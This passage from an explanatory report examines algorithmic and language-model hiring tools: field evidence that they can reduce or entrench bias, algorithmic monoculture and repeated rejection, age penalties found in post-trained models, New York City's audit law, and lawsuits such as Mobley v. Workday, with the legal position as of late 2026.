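Candidates picked by the algorithm but not by the screeners were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates picked by both. They were also 18% more likely to accept and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The algorithm led to more women, racial minorities, graduates of less selective colleges and people without a referral being hired. The gains came from these non-traditional candidates, so the screeners had been turning away good people.

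Cowgill argues that a model trained on biased decisions improved on them because the screeners were inconsistent as well as biased. A tired or cheerful screener sometimes lets through a candidate they would normally reject, and the company then finds out how that candidate does. This inconsistency produced by chance the kind of information that the exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration* is designed to collect.

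The set-up of his model can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a screener repeatedly chooses between a graduate of an ordinary college, who has a 50% chance of passing the interview, and a graduate of an elite college, who has a 30% chance. The screener prefers elite colleges but is inconsistent, and picks the ordinary graduate 40% of the time. The company's data record only who passed, so anyone who wasn't interviewed counts as not having passed. The recorded success rates are:

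ordinary college: 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

elite college: 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

An algorithm trained on these data will choose the ordinary graduate every time, which removes the bias. But if the screener picks the ordinary graduate only 30% of the time, the rates become 0.15 and 0.21. The algorithm will then choose the elite graduate every time, whereas the screener sometimes picked the stronger candidate. With these pass rates, the algorithm improves on the screener only if the screener picks the ordinary graduate more than 37.5% of the time.

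The same method can therefore remove a prejudice at one company and entrench it at another. Cowgill's findings come from one employer and one type of job, and his algorithm learned from that employer's own interview results. A general-purpose language model not trained on those results would not have this advantage.

### Why audits and field results can disagree

A name-swap audit compares a tool with an ideal screener whose decisions never depend on the name. An employer deciding whether to adopt the tool also needs to compare it with their current recruiters. Suppose the tool would advance 30% of men and 28% of women with identical applications, while the recruiters advance 20% of men and 15% of women. An audit would correctly show that the tool treats women worse because of their sex, but replacing the recruiters with the tool would narrow the gap from five percentage points to two.

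Cowgill similarly argues that inspecting the weights inside an algorithm can mislead auditors. An algorithm that deducts points for inexperience appears to hurt inexperienced applicants, but it will help them if the human screeners deducted more. In his experiment, the weights often pointed in the opposite direction from the algorithm's effect on a group. Avery and colleagues likewise concluded in 2024 that their tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than hiring without it. That conclusion depends on how biased the human evaluators were, and on women being more willing to finish an application when AI would assess it.

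A tool can also increase discrimination if the existing process is fairer than the tool. Participants in the Washington experiment chose evenly between the races until they saw biased recommendations, so even moderate bias in the tool made their choices less fair. Kline and colleagues found that callback gaps differ widely between large American employers, so the same tool could reduce discrimination at one firm and increase it at another.

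A tool can also pass an audit yet lead an employer to hire fewer women, because the audit starts with completed applications. If 42 of every 100 men finish a recorded interview but 37 of every 100 women do, a scorer that treats every recording equally will have proportionally fewer women to choose from. An employer can measure the tool's full effect by using it for a random share of applicants from the first invitation onwards, then comparing the two groups on who applies, who gets hired and how well they do the job.

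## What happens when many employers use similar models?

An applicant whom one employer rejects unfairly can apply to another. Human employers vary widely in how much they discriminate, so the applicant may do better at the next firm. Applying elsewhere helps less if the next firm uses the same software, which is likely to make the same mistake. When many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

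Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they all use the same screen with the same cut-off, all ten reject the same half of the applicants.

When employers share a screening model, a small bias can also leave many more people with no interviews. Suppose prejudice raises one group's rejection rate from 50% to 55%. If ten employers screen independently, the share of the group rejected by all ten rises from 0.5¹⁰ (about 0.10%) to 0.55¹⁰ (about 0.25%), which is one or two more people in every thousand. If they share one screen, it rises from 50% to 55%, which is 50 more people in every thousand. The group loses the same number of interviews in both cases, but the shared screen concentrates the losses on people who then get no interviews at all.

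### The number of jobs stays the same

These figures are for interviews, but a job market also has a limited number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, no matter how employers choose. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled such a market and found that sharing an algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. The people who do get hired are more likely to get their first choice, because they get offers from every employer when the shared algorithm rates them highly.

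Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that when an employer's first choice takes another job, the employer moves down the list, so one firm's runner-up can be hired by another. This is a good answer to the claim that shared software creates unemployment, but a weaker one to the worry about discrimination, because if a shared tool marked down older applicants, employers would fill the same number of jobs with younger people. Peng and Garg note that their results do not cover the spread of such biases.

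Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the effect on groups depends on which tools are available. If each tool ranked one group or another last, employers who all used the same tool would certainly shut out the group it ranked last, while employers using a mixture of tools might not shut out any group. If no tool ranked a whole group last, a shared tool could not shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. They also think discrimination may be easier to detect when one tool makes all the decisions. Their examples concern the complete exclusion of a group, so we can learn little from them about a bias of a few percentage points.

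### How a better tool can lead to worse hires

Sharing an algorithm may hurt employers too, even if it is more accurate than their recruiters. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rely on its own recruiters or on an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The employers choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

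One of their ranking models can be worked through with three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either employer. Suppose that recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of an employer's hire is then:

| This employer uses | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 1.241 | 1.229 |
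| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each employer gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each employer's hire averages 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would average if both relied on their recruiters. The employer who chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. Its own recruiters would have judged the candidates afresh, and might have noticed a good one whom the algorithm had ranked last.

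The main assumption is that recruiters at different employers make independent mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan object that recruiters share prejudices, for example against foreign accents, which makes their separate opinions less valuable. The loss is also small, about 0.5% in this example and 4% in one from Kleinberg and Raghavan. Under some ranking models there is no loss. Peng and Garg show that the loss can grow when there are many employers, because an applicant then needs only one of them to recognise their strengths.

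Other theoretical work is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss from sharing an algorithm and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), employers do much better by responding strategically to the algorithm's output than by simply following its recommendations. These models give little reason to expect a large loss for employers as a whole, though some loss is possible.

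### Repeated rejection by one vendor's software

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real applications. It uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to identify people who played like the client's current employees. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers typically rejected those applicants.

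Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Few applicants were evaluated by the same model at two companies, although employers sometimes shared one. More often, different models evaluated the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

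Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on the applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large American employers, and found no more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. They take this as a sign that the shared vendor caused the difference. But Kline and colleagues had made their invented applicants about equally appealing, whereas the people who applied through pymetrics were not. Weak applicants would be rejected repeatedly even if the employers had no vendor in common. Since Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, they can't tell how much of the repeated rejection the software caused.

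To test whether some people were unsuitable for every job, they had 495 of the models score 939 applicants, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Still, when they simulated people applying more widely to the kinds of jobs that similar applicants sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

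The results by race show that bias can vary between positions even when employers share a vendor. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But about 11% of positions, assessed individually, had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

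### Different language models make similar mistakes

Using different language models may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed existing results from two large sets of multiple-choice questions, one answered by 349 models and the other by 71. In the second set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

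Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers all used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure fell to about 20%, still far above the roughly 0.3% expected if they chose independently (0.75²⁰).

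Some of those applicants may have been poor matches for the job, in which case the models' shared judgement was correct. When the researchers simulated a full job market, with one opening at each employer, employers made the best hires with the latest models. These agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Hires were worst when every employer used the same randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument would suggest. But applicants who found jobs in that case got employers they preferred, as Peng and Garg had predicted.

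### Who loses when ten models agree?

Bone and colleagues examined whether similar models shut out some groups more than others. They tested ten families of open models from different companies, including Google, IBM and Alibaba, each in a base and a post-trained version. For each of 76 occupations, mostly ones that require a bachelor's degree, they generated ten vacancies, each with two applicants. They made eight versions of one applicant, covering every combination of Black or white, male or female, and younger or older. Names signalled race and sex, and graduation dates implied an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model chose between the two applicants 20 times for each version, with the order reversed half the time.

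An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If the models had decided independently, with even odds, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, all applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Lowest and highest rates among the eight identities | 2.9% and 8.3% | 12.2% and 21.7% |
| Variation in choices explained by qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |
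| Variation in choices explained by identity | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the rise in exclusion came from closer agreement about qualifications. After post-training, the average correlation between two models' preferences for the same applicants, averaged over the eight identities, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their biases rose by only 0.09. Some of this agreement is desirable, since ten competent recruiters comparing the same two people should often pick the same one.

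Qualifications can't explain the differences between groups, because each applicant had the same qualifications under all eight identities. Age made the most difference. Among post-trained models, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for older applicants, more than a third higher than the 14.5% for younger ones. Base models already penalised older applicants by about two percentage points, and post-trained models were a further 3.6 points less likely to pick them. This shift appeared in eight of the ten model families. The shift towards Black applicants was much less consistent, and it almost disappears without the Gemma and Granite models.

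For one family, Olmo, the researchers could also test versions saved during post-training. The age penalty grew from 5 points to 10 in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate example answers, and barely changed after that. The same stage also most improved how well the model used qualifications, so a developer who skipped it would lose much of the benefit of post-training, though this evidence comes from a single family.

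The age result is convincing as a comparison between models, but the exclusion rates do not estimate how many people real employers shut out. All ten models compared the same applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy, whereas a real job seeker meets different rivals at each employer. The rates also depend on the format. When the models rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion among post-trained models ranged from 47% to 55% across the identities, and older applicants again fared worse. The profiles were synthetic and gave little more than a job title, a degree and some skills. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and larger commercial models might behave differently.

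The study also has no data on how many employers use the same language model. Market shares are easier to find for specialist vendors. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that in 2023 more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used software from HireVue, which sells interview and assessment tools. The lawsuit against Workday, another widely used vendor of hiring software, also concerns repeated rejection.

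### Proposed remedies

Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how closely different firms' biases match, because no single firm can see the pattern. Bommasani and colleagues similarly propose that agencies monitor shared hiring software, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data. Their study shows that such measurement is possible with a vendor's cooperation, but not whether monitoring would reduce exclusion.

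Bone and colleagues also suggest that firms post-train models on their own data instead of the same public collections. Nobody has tested this in hiring. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies already make similar mistakes, which suggests that this might help less than hoped.

Bone and colleagues also mention negatively correlated sampling, a way of making a model's answers differ from one another. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested it on ordinary chatbot requests in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), asking a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one reply reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. People's choices among such replies then gave better data for teaching models different preferences. The method works for that purpose, but making chatbot replies more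 varied is very different from making a hiring shortlist fairer.

A lottery would break the pattern more directly. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes giving some places to the top candidates and drawing lots for the rest. An employer with 160 applicants and 40 interview places could invite the top 20, then fill the other 20 places by a draw among the next 40, with better odds for higher scores. In simulations with at least three decision-makers, such a lottery cut the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%, while the expected quality of those selected fell by about 2%. The researchers also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, again with small losses, but not in live hiring. A lottery based on biased scores would still give the disfavoured group worse odds, though fewer of its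 members would be rejected by every employer.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest the opposite approach, pooling several algorithms into one. In their simulations, averaging many independent estimates of each candidate produced better hires than either separate judgements or a single shared estimate. That could solve the problem Kleinberg and Raghavan describe, but averaging does not remove a bias that all the algorithms share, such as the age penalty Bone and colleagues found in post-trained models. An employer could start to address that penalty by deleting graduation dates, which were the only sign of age in the experiment.

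## What have required audits and lawsuits shown?

Employers and vendors have records of how hiring software treats real applicants, but they rarely publish them. The pymetrics study needed the vendor's cooperation. Without such cooperation, outsiders learn about products in use mainly from audits that laws require companies to publish and from documents that applicants can demand in lawsuits. Neither source has yet provided much evidence on whether a particular product discriminates.

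### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, it made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

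The law covers less software than its name suggests. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. An employer whose recruiters read résumés alongside the scores can decide that the law doesn't apply. But in experiments, people often follow biased recommendations, so a tool that officially only advises recruiters may still determine who gets an interview.

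*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors calculate impact ratios. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor does the same calculation with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.50 complies with it by publishing the figure, though the employer might be breaking other laws.

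The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, their scores follow bell curves, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 540 men and 460 women will score above the median:

0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85

If the employer interviews only the top 200, about 117 of them will be men and 83 women:

0.083 / 0.117 = 0.71

The published ratio would pass the four-fifths rule, while the selection that mattered to applicants would fail it.

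Missing data can hide just as much, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Say a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 220 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.88. It also selects 80 of another 200 people who didn't state their sex. If those 80 were all men and the 120 rejected were all women, the true ratio would be 0.62. That extreme is very unlikely, but auditors can't rule out less extreme cases. After accounting for missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools with published audits could be violating the four-fifths rule.

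They also criticise audits for combining data in ways that readers can't trace, and for using "test data" instead of real hiring records. Combining data can hide problems in individual jobs, as it did in the pymetrics records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an employer may leave out some periods of historical data if it discloses the choice. The rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect, so a careless or dishonest auditor could pick the sample with the best ratios.

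Even a perfect audit under this law would miss most of what experiments have found. It compares real applicants, so its ratios can't separate bias from differences in qualifications. It doesn't cover age or disability, for which post-trained language models show some of their clearest penalties. It also includes only people who applied, so it can't count those whom a recorded interview deterred from applying.

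### What employers published, and what the city checked

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Nobody outside a company can tell which of these applies, which is what the title refers to.

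According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports that the students found contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. A fifth of the ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. The high pass rate is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool, or to conclude that the law doesn't cover it, before publishing anything.

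Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. This software doesn't necessarily score anyone, so the 98% figure overstates how many audits there should be. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and the researchers spent hundreds of hours looking on careers pages, in privacy policies and elsewhere. Some employers and auditors had put each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results that applicants would need to see whether a tool had improved.

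The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called this enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The faults included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies' compliance. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Relying on complaints is a particular weakness because applicants who never saw a notice cannot know that a tool scored them.

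### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important American lawsuit about hiring software so far. Workday sells software that employers use to run recruitment, starting with the online application form. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017, and every employer had turned him down.

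#### A vendor as the employer's agent

American discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him file another. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted his argument that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she reasoned that a company that takes over an employer's traditional function of rejecting applicants is acting as its agent.

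Lin distinguished Workday's tools from ordinary software. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommend some applicants and reject others. Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone from historically Black colleges, when its customers don't know. Unless the vendor could be liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

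At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they make a plausible case. Mobley's résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, which could act as a proxy for race and age. One employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin found it plausible that software had made such decisions and that its algorithms were the common cause of so many rejections.

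A run of rejections is much weaker proof. The plaintiffs later took figures from a Workday witness's testimony that allow a rough comparison. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. An applicant with that chance each time would get no offers from 100 applications only about once in 2,700 cases. But if the chance were 2%, because the jobs were popular or a poor match, this would happen about 13% of the time. A rejection in the middle of the night doesn't establish the cause either, since an employer's own fixed rule can run at any hour.

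#### The age claim becomes a group case

Four other people over 40 supported Mobley with similar accounts. On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). It covered people aged 40 and over who had applied through the platform since September 2020.

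According to the order, one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin replied that the claim is about participating in the decision, which covers more than automatic rejection. She thought that applicants with different qualifications could still use common evidence to establish whether the system disadvantages people over 40.

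The decision was preliminary, and its only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify possible members of the collective. It also kept the distinction between Workday's AI and an employer's choices. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the collective includes only people whose applications went through AI features that the employer had turned on. It excludes anyone rejected by criteria the employer set itself. The employer is thus more likely than the vendor to be legally responsible for a fixed rule of the kind a fact-extraction system would apply.

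#### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Workday had relied partly on Congress's failure to pass an amendment that would have explicitly covered applicants. In July Lin refused to let the company appeal this point before the rest of the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

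The March order also dismissed two sets of claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. One set relied on California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although some plaintiffs lived outside California. The other was a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin saw nothing in the complaint to suggest how software would detect either condition.

On 22 June 2026 she let both proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the new complaint tied the screening to California, where Workday designs and runs its tools. For Hughes, it alleged that software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as another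 example. The *Hidden Workers* survey raised the same objection to filters for career gaps. Filtering on a fact that anyone can verify may thus lead to a disability claim.

After the June order, the claims stood as follows:

| Claim or theory | Position |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact on Black applicants, under Title VII | Continues |
| Disparate impact on women, under Title VII | Continues |
| Disparate impact on people aged 40 and over, under federal age law | Continues as a preliminary collective |
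| Disparate impact on disabled people, under the Americans with Disabilities Act | Continues, including Hughes's claim |
| Race, sex and age claims under California law | Continue |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed in June 2026, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it |
| Intentional discrimination by race and age | Dismissed in July 2024, but may return if evidence of intent emerges |
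| Liability as an employment agency | Dismissed in July 2024 |
| Liability as an employer that uses the tools on its own applicants | Dismissed in June 2026, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it |

Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else", and that the tools consider only job qualifications. It also says it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups.

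#### Why the evidence is still missing

The plaintiffs asked to see those tests, but a magistrate judge refused in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The privilege applied even though Workday had advertised that it did such testing. The ruling gives other vendors a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, which would keep unfavourable results from applicants and researchers.

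The plaintiffs also failed to get the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers, because the court found that the customers control those records. When the plaintiffs had demanded the records from customers, some told them to ask Workday. Strydom reports that in July the court decided that Workday did not possess the data either, even though it is stored on Workday's servers. The records are in separate accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. The magistrate judge did order Workday to produce official reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring.

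On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that:

- the proposed classes would take in millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, each of which chose its own settings and made its own decisions
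- the three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data
- no evidence shows that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people in the collective
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections

It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

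That last comparison doesn't show whether older applicants did worse where the AI was on, because most applications end in rejection or silence everywhere. It would be strong evidence if the rates of rejection and silence were also the same. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared before and after employers switched a feature on. Graduation dates could stand in for age. The records needed for this belong to the employers, so the plaintiffs' lack of proof is partly a result of the rulings on data and is not evidence that the tools are fair.

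Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will decide whether the applicants can sue together, not whether the software discriminated. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### A rule that somebody wrote down

In August 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the EEOC, without admitting wrongdoing. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that the software had turned away more than 200 qualified people.

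One applicant discovered the rule by applying twice. The software immediately rejected the application with her real date of birth, but the company offered her an interview when she sent an otherwise identical one with a later date. This was a correspondence experiment with a single pair of applications, which could reveal an absolute rule but not a penalty of a few percentage points. The alleged rule was a simple age limit that any computer since the 1960s could have applied, so the case provides no evidence about bias that a model has learned, although it is often cited as the first settlement over AI in hiring.

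### Credit-reporting law and Eightfold

In January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold, the hiring-software company whose Match Score product appeared in an earlier comparison, in a California court. They argue that when Eightfold gathers information about applicants and scores them for employers, it produces a consumer report, like the ones that credit bureaus and background-check firms sell. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to know about such reports, see them and dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs do not accuse Eightfold of discrimination. The company denies that it collects data in the way they describe and says it uses what applicants and employers provide.

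If the argument succeeds, it could help individual applicants more than an audit does, because they could see the information behind their scores and correct it. How much this helps would depend on the tool's design, since a wrong date is much easier to dispute than a score for overall fit. Applicants still couldn't tell from their own files how the software treats groups, such as whether it scores men and women differently.

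### The law in December 2026

No federal law specifically requires employers to test hiring software for bias, tell applicants about it or have a person review its decisions. General discrimination laws apply, but the government has largely stopped enforcing their rules on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to eliminate the use of disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has deleted its guidance on assessing disparate impact in hiring algorithms. It had earlier filed a brief supporting Mobley, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

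Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, because Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991 and a president can't repeal a statute. The Justice Department's narrower reading of the law, published in June 2026, does not bind the courts. But private plaintiffs have to obtain the data first, and the Workday case shows how difficult that can be.

California's civil-rights rules on automated decisions have applied since October 2025. They confirm that employers and their agents are liable for discriminatory software, and require them to keep the relevant records for four years. They don't require bias tests, but a court can consider whether an employer ran any and how good they were. Separate California privacy rules, which employers must follow from 1 January 2027, entitle applicants to notice before software replaces human judgement in a hiring decision. Applicants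 also have a right to information about how the software works and, with exceptions, a right to opt out.

An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even without intent. It also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring. Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills. An employer can't escape liability by blaming its vendor's software, but the applicant still has to prove discrimination.

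Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As passed, it would require employers that use high-risk systems to assess them for discrimination every year, explain rejections, and let applicants correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a person. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it, so the text and start date may have changed.

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for likely biases, test the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign trained staff to oversee it and tell applicants that it is being used. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A ban on software that infers emotions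 in the workplace has applied since February 2025.

| Law | Bias testing | Telling applicants | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly, for race and sex | Yes | No |
| California civil-rights rules | Not required, but can count in court | No | No |
| California privacy rules | Risk assessment | Yes | An appeal to a person can replace the opt-out |
| Illinois | No | Yes | No |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Yearly assessment | Yes | On appeal, where feasible |
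| EU AI Act | By the developer | Yes | Yes |

These duties would catch different problems. New York's ratios could reveal a large gap by race or sex, but not its cause. The assessments in Colorado's 2024 law and the EU's could improve on this by covering age and disability, though much depends on which tests companies choose. Applicants learn from notices that software is involved, but not whether it is biased. Human review is the least promising of these duties for finding bias, because a reviewer who sees one application at a time can't tell whether the software would have scored it differently under another name.

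None of these laws explicitly requires a name-swap test, the method used in most of the experiments. A vendor could run thousands of matched pairs through its own product in an afternoon, and it would need that many to detect a gap of one percentage point.
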